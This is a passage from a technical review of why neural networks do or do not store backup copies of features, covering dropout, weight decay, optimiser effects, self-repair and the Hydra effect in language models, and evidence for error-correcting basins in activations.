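Penalties also make values less exact. Suppose a network learns to reproduce a value *x*, which has a variance of 1, by minimising the squared error plus a tenth of the penalty. With an L2 penalty on both layers, the best network returns 0.9*x*, however many copies it has. If the penalty covers only the reading weights, the best network returns 0.91*x* with one copy and 0.99*x* with ten.

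Many probes are examples of the reading-only case. A researcher who fits a linear probe to a finished network often adds an L2 penalty, which applies only to the probe's reading weights because the network has already written the copies. The probe therefore spreads its weight over every neuron that carries the value, even if the network itself reads only one.

### Why dropout does pay

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in a small training set. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) typically switched off about half of the hidden neurons at each training step. On a standard set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 1.60 per cent of the images, and a somewhat larger network with dropout misclassified 1.35 per cent.

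"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" explains that a neuron can't depend on many particular partners if any of them may be missing. It compares this to conspiracies, where ten groups of five people are more likely to cause havoc than one group of fifty. If each person turns up half of the time and a plot needs everyone in its group, at least one of the ten small groups succeeds 27 per cent of the time, while the group of fifty almost never does.

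The benefit of copies is easy to calculate. Let each neuron survive with probability *q*, and let the network divide the surviving activations by *q*, which keeps their average right. If *q* is 0.5, a single neuron gives either 0 or 2*x*, so its error has a variance of *x*². With *n* copies that survive or fail independently, the variance is

*x*²(1 − *q*)/(*qn*),

which is a tenth as large for ten copies. Weight decay gave a tie because the network could balance the writing weights against the reading weights. That doesn't help against dropout, because the variance depends only on how much each neuron contributes in the end.

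With mild dropout, plain copying improves precision slowly. If a network loses 10 per cent of its neurons and stores a character count of 42 in one of them, the typical error is 14 characters. Ten copies reduce the error to 4.4 characters, and reducing it to 1 takes 196 copies.

Copies also take neurons from other features. Suppose two neurons can hold either two separate features or two copies of one, each feature has a variance of 1, and the readout is linear. The best readout of a single neuron has a squared error of 1 − *q*, and the best readout of two copies has (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). If the second feature has a fraction *I* of the first one's importance, a copy is better than the second feature only when

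*I* < (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

The limit is a third if dropout removes half of the neurons, and about a twentieth if it removes a tenth. So even with dropout, a crowded network should give up only minor features to make room for such copies.

### Better codes than copies

Srivastava and colleagues call many copies of each neuron "a poor solution", for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. Two on/off neurons can instead be protected by adding a third that is on when exactly one of them is on. If any one of the three fails and the readout can identify which, the other two determine its value. Copying both original neurons would also protect against any single failure, but it would take four neurons instead of three.

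The difference grows with the number of features. Suppose a layer has to preserve a thousand yes-or-no features, dropout removes 10 per cent of its neurons, and the chance of losing any feature should be about 1 per cent. Copying requires five neurons per feature, or 5,000 neurons. A good error-correcting code needs only about 1,150, because each neuron helps to protect many features. But the readout then has to solve a large set of equations, which may be hard for a few layers of ReLU neurons.

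Marshall and Kirchner calculated how much capacity such a code preserves in a deep network. If dropout removes a fraction *D* of the neurons in each of *N* layers, capacity without error correction shrinks to (1 − *D*)ᴺ of its original size, because each layer loses part of what the last one passed on. With error correction at every layer, it shrinks only to 1 − *D*. For 24 layers and 10 per cent dropout, that is 8 per cent without error correction and 90 per cent with it. The gap should be smaller in a transformer, whose residual stream carries information past each layer.

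Researchers looked for redundancy in a trained image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and then reconstructs them. They measured how the variance of each layer's activations divides among its principal components. If most neurons repeat one another, a few components hold nearly all the variance. Stronger dropout generally concentrated the variance in fewer components. Random projections of a layer's activations also explained more of the input, as expected if the information had spread across neurons.

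This measure detects only some kinds of redundancy. The three-neuron code above has equal variance in all three directions, so it would appear to have no redundancy. A network that discarded fine detail would also have a steep pattern, even if it had no backups. Marshall and Kirchner didn't identify the code their network had learned.

The same measure suggested little redundancy in GPT-2 XL, although OpenAI trained GPT-2 with 10 per cent dropout. The variance fell off slowly across components in every layer. However, the fit used only the tenth to the fiftieth components, a small part of the full set.

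Deleting neurons is a more direct test. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add on a clock with 31 hours. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and 40 per cent of the number pairs served as a test. They measured the spread of the work by an effective number of neurons,

(Σ *a*ᵢ)²/Σ *a*ᵢ²,

where *a*ᵢ is the combined size of neuron *i*'s outgoing weights. This is 256 if all the neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, and 1 if only a single neuron has any.

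| Training | Effective neurons, of 256 | Average accuracy under random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with an L2 penalty | 154 | 67% |
| The same with 10% dropout | 243 | 79% |
| The same with 50% dropout | 253 | 82% |

The last column shows test accuracy without retraining, averaged over deletions of up to 80 per cent of the first hidden layer. Dropout therefore spreads the computation across neurons and makes the network more robust, as the calculation predicts. But the layer had far more neurons than the task needed, so backups did not take capacity from other features.

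### How much dropout and weight decay language models get

Most large language models now train without dropout (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*). Older models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a rate of 10 per cent, whereas Meta's 2023 report on LLaMA doesn't mention dropout. Developers stopped using it mainly because its purpose is to prevent overfitting, and a model that reads each text only once has little opportunity to overfit.

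Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether dropout helps. They trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. The models without dropout did best at predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions. Applying dropout only in the first 35 per cent of training also made the models worse. This is good evidence against using dropout in models of that size, but it doesn't show whether the developers of today's largest closed models use it.

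The researchers also tried to change facts in the trained BERT models. With MEND, a method that edits the weights, they succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. Their explanation is that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some. With ReFT, which edits the activations instead, dropout made no clear difference. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't count the copies or delete them one at a time, so dropout may have made MEND's edits harder in some other way.

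Dropout could return if developers run short of new text and train repeatedly on what they have. *No Train No Gain* (2023) mentions dropout's known benefits for language models trained on repeated data.

Weight decay is more common, and *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) calls 0.1 the usual default strength. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that removing weight decay made a billion-parameter model learn faster during a single pass over 96 billion tokens.

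Weight decay helps much more with repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million unique tokens. Much stronger weight decay, with the learning rate and number of passes tuned to match, lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. But a stronger penalty on both layers still penalises copies and a single neuron equally. The two most common regularisers therefore explain little about backups in large language models, because weight decay doesn't reward them and developers mostly leave out dropout, which does. Some models make up for deleted parts even though they trained without dropout.

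### Noise in the neurons and noise in the input

Dropout noise grows with a neuron's activation, so a larger activation offers no protection. Additive noise stays the same size, so a neuron can drown it out by becoming more active. If a neuron has the activation *ax* plus noise of typical size σ, the readout divides by *a* and is left with an error of σ/*a*. Averaging *n* such neurons with independent noise gives

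σ/(*a*√*n*).

With σ at 0.2 and *a* at 1, the error is 0.2 with one neuron and 0.1 with four. Copies help here because each neuron has reached its maximum size.

Suppose instead that the limit applies to the neurons' total energy, *na*². With four neurons, *a* must fall to 0.5, so each neuron has an error of 0.4. Averaging the four brings the error back to 0.2, the same as one neuron alone.

The second limit fits a transformer better. ReLU neurons have no upper bound, and rescaling the residual stream limits its total size but not any single entry. Weight decay also penalizes the sum of the squared writing weights. Independent noise would therefore do little to favour copies in a transformer.

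A trained language model usually has no random internal noise, but interference from other features has a similar effect. This interference is already in the residual stream when a layer reads a value, so every copy of the value has the same error, and averaging the copies can't remove it.

Input noise can even favour using fewer neurons, as it did in the many-circuit network that Linda and Phil describe. Linda meant the noise to imitate interference from earlier layers.

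A simple calculation shows why spreading lets in more of this noise. Suppose a network has *T* circuits and *D* neurons, each circuit uses *k* neurons with reading weights of 1/*k*, and two circuits share at most one neuron. Each neuron then serves *kT*/*D* circuits and passes on the noise from all their inputs. If the neurons act linearly, the noise that a circuit picks up from the others has a variance of

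(*T*/*D* − 1/*k*)σ².

With twice as many circuits as neurons, this is σ² for one neuron per circuit and 1.8σ² for five. The increase is modest but could be enough to break the tie under squared error. The experiment is informal, and Linda and Phil give no figures for it. A loss that rewards keeping the circuits distinguishable might have led to a compromise.

### Rounding in low-precision training

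Many networks are trained partly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. Rounding these numbers creates errors, and averaging identical copies of a value doesn't remove them, because every copy rounds in the same way. For example, one common 8-bit format keeps four significant binary digits, so between 32 and 64 it can represent only every fourth whole number. Ten copies of the count 43 would all be rounded to 44, and their average would also be 44.

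Storing the remainder in a second number works much better. The pair 44 and −1 represents 43 exactly, and similar pairs likewise represent every count from 0 to 149, as long as the network adds them at higher precision. This encoding has no redundancy. Low precision therefore favours splitting a value into a coarse part and a fine part, much as decimal digits do.

Copies of a value become useful if the computer rounds each one up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, because their errors are then independent. Copies of different sizes may also round differently. This argument rests only on arithmetic. Researchers could test it on a language model by training the same model at two levels of precision and comparing how well each version's encodings work after part of them is deleted.

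### How gradient descent breaks a tie

When storing a value in one neuron or many gives the same training loss, the outcome depends on the starting weights and how training adjusts them. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and a network learns a weight for each, with the loss lowest when the weights sum to 1. If both weights start at zero, they receive the same gradient at every step and end at 0.5 each. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, each rises by 0.4, and they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Gradient descent spreads the weight here without any penalty or noise.

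The result changes if the network also learns the writing weights. A neuron's contribution *uv* then grows in proportion to its current size, because a larger reading weight gives a larger gradient to the writing weight, and vice versa. Sager and colleagues prove that in a simple linear network, the ratio between neurons' contributions stays constant throughout training if each neuron starts balanced, with *u* equal to *v*. If two neurons start with contributions of 0.01 and 0.001, they end with 0.91 and 0.09. An even split would have had the same total penalty.

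If both neurons instead receive gradients of equal size at each step, their weights grow by equal amounts, and their contributions end at 0.55 and 0.45. Sager and colleagues used this idea to change how the clock networks divide the computation among neurons. At every step, they rescaled the gradients for the neurons in the first hidden layer to equal size, without changing their directions. The effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254 of 256, while accuracy on unseen pairs fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

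Both networks add by combining waves of different frequencies, like the smaller clock network whose neurons each contribute to the choice of answer. But the network with equal gradients depends on more of the 15 available frequencies. Sager and colleagues measured accuracy after removing either the strongest frequencies from the first layer's weights or everything except those frequencies.

| Change to the first layer | Ordinary gradients | Equal gradients |
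|---|---|---|
| Remove the 2 strongest frequencies | 83% | 91% |
| Remove the 4 strongest | 44% | 73% |
| Keep only the 6 strongest | 86% | 69% |
| Keep only the 8 strongest | 97% | 86% |

So changing only the learning rule can alter how redundant an encoding is, even though the task, data and loss stay the same.

The ordinary network starts out well spread. When it has memorised the training pairs but can't yet handle new ones, nearly all its neurons have outgoing weights of similar size. The work becomes concentrated later, as the network learns the general method. (Researchers call this delayed success grokking.)

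Sager and colleagues traced the concentration to how they combined weight decay with the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients still take full-sized steps. They added the weight decay to the gradient before this division, so when a neuron's gradient was weak, the decay made up most of each step and shrank the neuron's weights towards zero. About 84 of the 256 neurons ended up nearly unused.

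Two further experiments support this explanation. Weakening the decay for neurons with weak gradients, without changing the gradients themselves, spread the work almost evenly. Equalising the gradients while keeping each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay left the work concentrated. So an L2 penalty that in theory favours neither fewer neurons nor more can favour fewer once Adam rescales it.

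The concentrated network can lose many of its nearly unused neurons, but they don't compensate for the loss of important ones. The researchers could remove 62 per cent of its neurons, smallest first, before accuracy fell below 90 per cent. They could remove only 20 per cent from the spread network, which had equal gradients. But when they removed the most important neurons first, accuracy fell below 50 per cent after 23 deletions in the concentrated network and 61 in the spread one.

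Spare neurons helped the concentrated network learn a new task. It learned subtraction after 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for the spread network and 1,410 for one that started from scratch. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the nearly unused neurons before training it on subtraction.

### The same effect in a small language model

Sager and colleagues also trained a 30-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories. They compared Adam plus an L2 penalty with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient.

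| Training | Neurons nearly unused | Loss | Average score under random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam with an L2 penalty | 24% | 1.378 | 0.42 |
| The same, with decay matched to each neuron's gradient | 1.3% | 1.367 | 0.49 |
| AdamW | 0.9% | 1.330 | 0.49 |

AdamW is a common choice for language models, so we would expect most of their neurons to stay in use, but that alone doesn't make an encoding redundant. The neurons in the clock network all help compute one sum, while those in a language model may hold thousands of different features, each with no backup. The better scores under random deletion are consistent with more redundancy, but the experiment didn't track individual facts or values, and its model is very small by current standards.

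AdamW didn't always keep the work spread out. In a transformer with 4,096 neurons that learned the clock task, Sager and colleagues found an effective share of only 61 per cent. The gradients had become so small that a tiny constant in Adam's formula, included to prevent division by zero, dominated the steps. Applying weight decay only to the weight matrices, as most current training code does, raised the share to 82 per cent.

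### Features that share a neuron by accident

Random starting weights can also make features share neurons, even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work on such networks by Lecomte and colleagues (2024). Two features may happen to start out strongest on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours few active neurons can preserve the overlap. This is called incidental polysemanticity because it doesn't come from a shortage of neurons.

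Suppose a network uses the same weights to write and read features, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, and has an L1 penalty on its activations. Training it to reconstruct a feature increases each of the feature's weights in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty reduces every weight at the same constant rate. Small weights therefore shrink to zero, and only the largest remains. Spreading the feature evenly over ten neurons would give an L1 penalty of √10, or about 3.2, compared with 1 for a single neuron.

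With *n* features and *m* neurons, any two features have a chance of 1/*m* of starting out strongest on the same neuron. If their weights there have the same sign, they interfere, and training tends to separate them. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative and the ReLU on the output removes it, so nothing pushes the features apart. Half of the coincidences are of this kind, which gives an expected

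*n*(*n* − 1)/(4*m*)

shared pairs. For 256 features and 1,024 neurons, that is about 16 pairs, although there are four neurons for every feature. It would take more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

This calculation assumes that two features are never active together. If they sometimes are, the shared neuron gives wrong values on those inputs. This creates an incentive to separate the features, though training may still fail to separate them. Accidental sharing can thus make an encoding approximate even in a wide network, but not redundant, because each feature still depends on a single neuron. Lecomte and colleagues found accidental sharing both in theory and in trained networks, but in simplified settings.

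### Objectives that penalise copies

Some training methods explicitly discourage redundancy. Barlow Twins, which Zbontar and colleagues introduced in 2021 for images without labels, gives a network two distorted versions of each picture. It measures the correlation *C*ᵢⱼ between output *i* for one version and output *j* for the other, and minimises

Σ (1 − *C*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ *C*ᵢⱼ²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of different outputs. The first term makes each output agree across the two versions, and the second makes different outputs uncorrelated. One output that ignores the distortions costs nothing. Ten identical copies of it have 90 correlations of 1 between them, which costs 90λ, or 0.45 if λ is 0.005.

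Some decorrelation penalties use covariances between neurons, which shrink when the activations do. A network can then reduce the penalty while keeping its copies by making the activations smaller and enlarging the weights that read them, unless something limits those weights too. Barlow Twins prevents this by using correlations, which don't depend on the size of the activations.

Neither kind of penalty detects every backup. Decorrelation removes plain copies but can leave an error-correcting code unchanged. In the three-neuron code, for example, if the first two neurons are independent and each is on half of the time, every pair of neurons is uncorrelated, so the penalty is zero. Any neuron can still be worked out from the other two.

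Ordinary next-token prediction has no decorrelation penalty, so the only disadvantage of a copy is that it uses up neurons and dimensions. Klein and Nabi (2022) added such a penalty when they tuned pretrained language models to turn whole sentences into vectors that are easy to compare. Their results don't show whether the same penalty would remove backup copies from a model that predicts text, or how much it would reduce that model's accuracy.

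## Backup and error correction in trained language models

Ordinary training does little to encourage backup copies in a language model, yet models often keep working after researchers delete part of them. Researchers have used such deletions since 2022 to see what the remaining parts do. More recent experiments instead change a model's activations slightly and measure how well later layers counteract the change.

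### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the next word should be "Anna". Some attention heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others keep attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers disabled the name mover heads, other heads began copying the name, which they don't normally do on this task. The researchers called these backup name mover heads.

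Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that, on text more varied than the original task, backup heads sometimes copy names even while the model is intact. They also copy names on the original task if they receive the same residual stream that the name movers received. So the backup heads seem to have the same ability as the name movers, but not to use it when an earlier head has already copied the name.

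### The Hydra effect

GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and the researchers who found its backup heads suspected that dropout had caused them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without any dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt.

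Part of what a layer adds to the residual stream directly changes the score of the model's most likely next token. McGrath and colleagues compared this direct effect with how far the score fell when they disabled the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, even though disabling a layer also removes an input that later layers may need.

Later layers compensated for the disabled attention layer. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to add more to the top token's score, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later layers of neurons normally lower that score, an effect called erasure, and they lowered it less once the attention layer had stopped raising it. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Attention contributed more when the damage was in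 earlier layers. When the damage was at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from reduced erasure.

Compensation can therefore develop without dropout, although dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent might occasionally break a component during training, which would favour networks that still work without it.

### What a deletion can't distinguish

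The four invented cases in the table show why these results are hard to interpret. They use Rushing and Nanda's definition of self-repair, which is the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the deleted part's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

| What the other parts do | Deleted head adds | Other parts add, before → after | Total score, before → after | Self-repair |
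|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy is active all the time | 2 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 0 |
| A later head takes over | 2 | 0 → 1.4 | 2 → 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Later neurons stop opposing the head | 2 | −1.4 → 0 | 0.6 → 0 | 1.4 |
| Nothing, because the task never used the head | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

The score falls by 0.6 and the self-repair is 1.4 whether a later head takes over from the deleted head or later neurons stop counteracting it. But nothing still supports the right answer unless a later head has taken over. The Hydra effect includes both responses, so its 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how much information survived.

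When a component is deleted, an exact copy of it scores zero for self-repair because the copy's output doesn't change. The copy still protects the prediction if the correct token continues to outscore every wrong one. Studies of self-repair therefore can't count copies. To count them, researchers would have to delete one part and test whether a newly fitted readout can recover the value from what is left.

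Deleting part of a model may also do no harm because the test does not depend on that part. Rushing and Nanda found that individual heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 0.1 nats on 2 per cent of tokens. Deleting it raises the average loss by 0.002 nats, which is easy to overlook, even if the model has no substitute for the head.

### Self-repair of single heads

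Disabling a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda disabled single attention heads in several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. The models showed self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. There was almost none on some tokens, while on others the later parts of the model overcompensated, and the model gave the correct token a higher score than before the head was disabled.

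Some of this repair comes from normalisation. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, and the division then enlarges everything that remains. Let *S* be the factor before the deletion and *S*′ the factor afterwards. If the replacement output has no direct effect, the correct token's score changes by

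(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × (original score) − (*S*/*S*′) × (head's direct effect).

Suppose the original score is 15, the head adds 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The change from *S* to *S*′ offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop, without a response from any head or neuron.

Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30 per cent of self-repair to normalisation in one place, but elsewhere they give the figure as a share of the head's direct effect. The method of deletion also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing the output with zeros shortened the residual stream on all the tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, compared with 91 per cent of them when the replacement was output from unrelated text.

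A few neurons often account for much of the remaining repair, usually by erasing less. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. This is evidence against there being neurons that exist mainly to repair that head.

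Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the view that repair is a by-product of how layers normally work. They suggest that the residual stream holds a provisional prediction and that many layers reduce whatever error remains in it. If an early head fails to copy a name, the signal that the name needs copying remains, so a later head can copy it. Some heads also contribute less when the researchers add the head's own output to its input, as if that output signalled that the copying had already been done.

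This explanation can't be complete. Heads that copy information from the previous token don't seem to have substitutes, and neither do induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal, but it suggests that a model may have several heads for one job and no backup for another.

### Deleting and reversing whole layers

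According to McGrath and colleagues, Veit and others deleted entire layers in 2016 from image networks whose layers add to a running total, as a transformer's do. They concluded that such a network behaves like a collection of shallower networks, and that its layers often don't depend on one another.

Deleting a layer looks harmless even without any backup, because each layer only adds to a running total. Suppose 32 layers each add a vector of the same length, all at right angles. Removing one layer takes away 1/32 of the total's squared length, so the total's direction turns by only about 10 degrees. The values that layer added are lost, but later layers still receive nearly the same vector. The prediction suffers only if it depended on one of the lost values.

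The layers of a trained language model aren't independent. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine between the two layers' vectors averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, where −1 would mean they pointed in opposite directions. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. If two successive layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first.

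Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was responding to the first by multiplying the first layer's vector by factors from 0 to 2 before the second layer read the stream. The second layer opposed the vector more strongly as the vector was scaled up. When they removed the vector, the second layer often wrote something in the removed vector's direction instead, especially early in the network. Deleting a layer can therefore remove the next layer's correction, or even turn that correction into a partial replacement for the deleted layer's output.

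The correction is selective. The researchers estimated how the second layer responds to a small change in each of the fifty directions along which the first layer's vector is largest. Together, these directions account for just over 15 per cent of that vector's variance. For some directions, the second layer cancelled the change almost completely, and for the others it increased the change by about half.

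The researchers suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next one, after taking in more context, removes the wrong ones. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as the scale of the number, and the next might keep only "million". The researchers didn't test this directly, but it fits their finding that corrections are most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text.

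In the OLMo 7B model, this behaviour was absent after 5 per cent of training, had begun to appear by 21 per cent and then grew stronger. It never appeared in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suspect this may be because those models use dropout. If so, dropout would discourage one form of correction between layers while encouraging copies. But GPT-2 and Llama 3 differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of dropout.

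### Why computing in superposition needs error correction

A network that crowds features together benefits from correcting errors even if none of its components fail. A single layer may tolerate the interference between overlapping features, but a deep network computes new features from earlier ones, layer after layer, so the interference accumulates unless something removes it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) attributes this argument to Hänni and colleagues (2024).

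Interference can build up across layers if nothing corrects it. In the earlier crowding example, 50 of 100,000 yes-or-no features are active in 8,192 dimensions, and the typical interference in one reading is 0.078. Suppose that each of 20 layers adds new, independent interference of this size and passes on the old interference unchanged. The squares of independent errors add, so the typical total reaches 0.078 × √20, or 0.35. If a reading above 0.5 counts as active, about 7,600 inactive features would be misread as active on every input.

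Suppose instead that each layer resets every reading below 0.5 to 0 and every reading above it to 1. Errors then never build up, and over all 20 layers a false reading occurs on about one input in 6,400. The network gains this reliability without storing anything twice, because it uses the gap between 0 and 1.

A linear map can't do the resetting. Borobia and colleagues prove that if a linear readout of *F* features from *d* dimensions returns each active feature at its full value, the mean squared interference between pairs of features is at least

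(*F* − *d*)/(*d*(*F* − 1)).

With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, no choice of directions and linear readout weights can bring the root-mean-square interference between features below 0.0153, and random directions already give about 0.0156. Removing much more interference therefore requires something nonlinear, such as neurons or the softmax in attention.

Adler and Shavit (2024) studied certain families of yes-or-no tasks in which few features are active. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in such a family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

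Suppose a network has to produce 100,000 outputs, each of which is on when two particular inputs out of 100,000 are both on. There are about 5 billion possible pairs, so specifying one output takes about 32 bits, and specifying all of them takes about 3.2 million bits. If each weight can hold 4 usable bits, the network needs roughly 800,000 weights, or a square matrix about 900 neurons wide. With a million inputs and a million outputs, the width rises to about 3,100.

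By comparison, storing 50 active features out of 100,000 takes a width of about 380, ignoring constant factors, and storing 50 out of a million takes only about 500. A network that computes with many features is therefore likely to run short of width for computation well before it runs out of room to store them. That leaves less width for spare copies and makes error correction more useful.

Error correction works only if disturbed values can be distinguished from legitimate ones. A value of 0.1 for "this text is in French" is clearly a disturbed 0. But if a disturbance moves the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku along its curve from 42 to 45, the result is a valid encoding of 45. Later layers could remove the part of a disturbance that pushes the vector off the curve, but they can't undo a shift along it without a second source of information. A model can therefore correct errors well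 and still store graded values only approximately.

### Disturbing a model along its own features

If language models do correct interference, they should react more strongly to a change along a real feature's direction than to a meaningless mixture of directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by rotating the residual stream at an early layer. If **a** is the original vector and **d** is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, a rotation by the angle α gives

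cos α · **a** + sin α · |**a**| **d**,

which has the same length as **a**. They then measured how far the stream had moved in the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. Small rotations had almost no effect. Beyond a certain angle, the effect grew quickly. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded the angle at which each direction broke out of it.

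The researchers had to guess the model's features. Their main candidates were contrastive directions, made by averaging the difference between the activations for matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for concepts such as gender, wealth and tense and for natural and programming languages. For each pair of directions with little overlap, they measured how large a disturbance it took to break the plateau along each direction and along mixtures of the two.

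The exponent *p* summarises the result. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of disturbance along the two directions, each divided by the amount that would break the plateau by itself. The researchers found that mixtures break the plateau close to the curve

*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ = 1.

If *p* is 2, the curve is a circle, so only the total size of the disturbance matters. If *p* is above 2, the curve bulges outwards, and a disturbance that mixes the two directions has to be larger than one along a single direction to have the same effect. An even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large. The last column of the table gives this factor for the median exponents in Gemma-2-9B.

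| Type of direction | Mean *p* | Median *p* | Extra size an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| From a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Chosen for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 | −0.5% |

(A sparse autoencoder, like the crosscoder used on Haiku, rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features.) The most demanding control used differences between unrelated texts, which come from real activations just as the contrastive directions do and differ only in lacking a shared concept. Their exponent was close to 2. The exponent for the contrastive directions stayed above 2 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or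 the measure of the effect.

The difference is only 5 per cent for two directions, but interference comes from many features at once. If the same rule holds for *k* equally sensitive features, a disturbance spread evenly over them has to be *k*^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large as one along a single feature to have the same effect. For 50 features and a *p* of 2.3, that is 29 per cent larger. The protection is therefore modest, without the sharp threshold in the calculation with 20 layers.

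The true exponent may be higher, because a contrastive direction probably matches the model's feature only roughly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on a small artificial network that removes noise from known features. Along the true features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those features. An exponent of 3.2 would mean that a disturbance spread over 50 features has to be about twice as large as one along a single feature to have the same effect. Because the network had random weights with only a few settings tuned, this test can confirm that the method detects error correction, but not that training produces it.

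Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also offer other explanations. The plateaus could reflect some general robustness unrelated to interference, or the model might push disturbed activations back towards the region where activations normally lie, without treating any fixed set of directions as features. A high exponent *p* also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest *p* found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

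### Basins around natural activations

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied the region where activations normally lie in four Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew a circle centred on the origin and passing through a real activation. They then ran every point on the circle through a few layers and measured how much the layers stretched or compressed each part of it.

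Around a real activation, the layers stretched the circle less than elsewhere, so nearby vectors ended up relatively close together. The researchers call such a region a basin. When a circle passed through two activations from different pieces of text, the layers usually stretched a section between them strongly. The layers therefore reduce small disturbances around each activation while moving different activations apart.

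The pattern depends on more than the overall distribution of activations. Finlayson and colleagues made synthetic activations with the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as the real ones. Most pairs of synthetic activations lay in one basin, with no barrier between them. In every model, a real pair had a higher barrier than a synthetic pair at least 93.8 per cent of the time.

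Layers usually lengthen a real activation slightly, but many layers shortened the synthetic ones. After several more layers, the synthetic activations grew at nearly the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gradually moves unnatural activations into natural regions.

Basins also reflect a text's content, or at least its language. In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek texts each fell into a separate basin, and the English basin was by far the largest.

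How exactly the character count is encoded depends on what happens between very similar activations, such as those for 42 and 43 characters. A separate basin for every count would make the encoding nearly exact, while one long basin along the whole curve would keep the count on the curve but leave it approximate. The study compared activations from unrelated texts, and Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for the same token in slightly different contexts, where the activations may lie on a smooth surface. Many of the experiments also removed the preceding text to isolate the effect of the neurons, so they leave out much of what attention might correct.

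### The missing comparison

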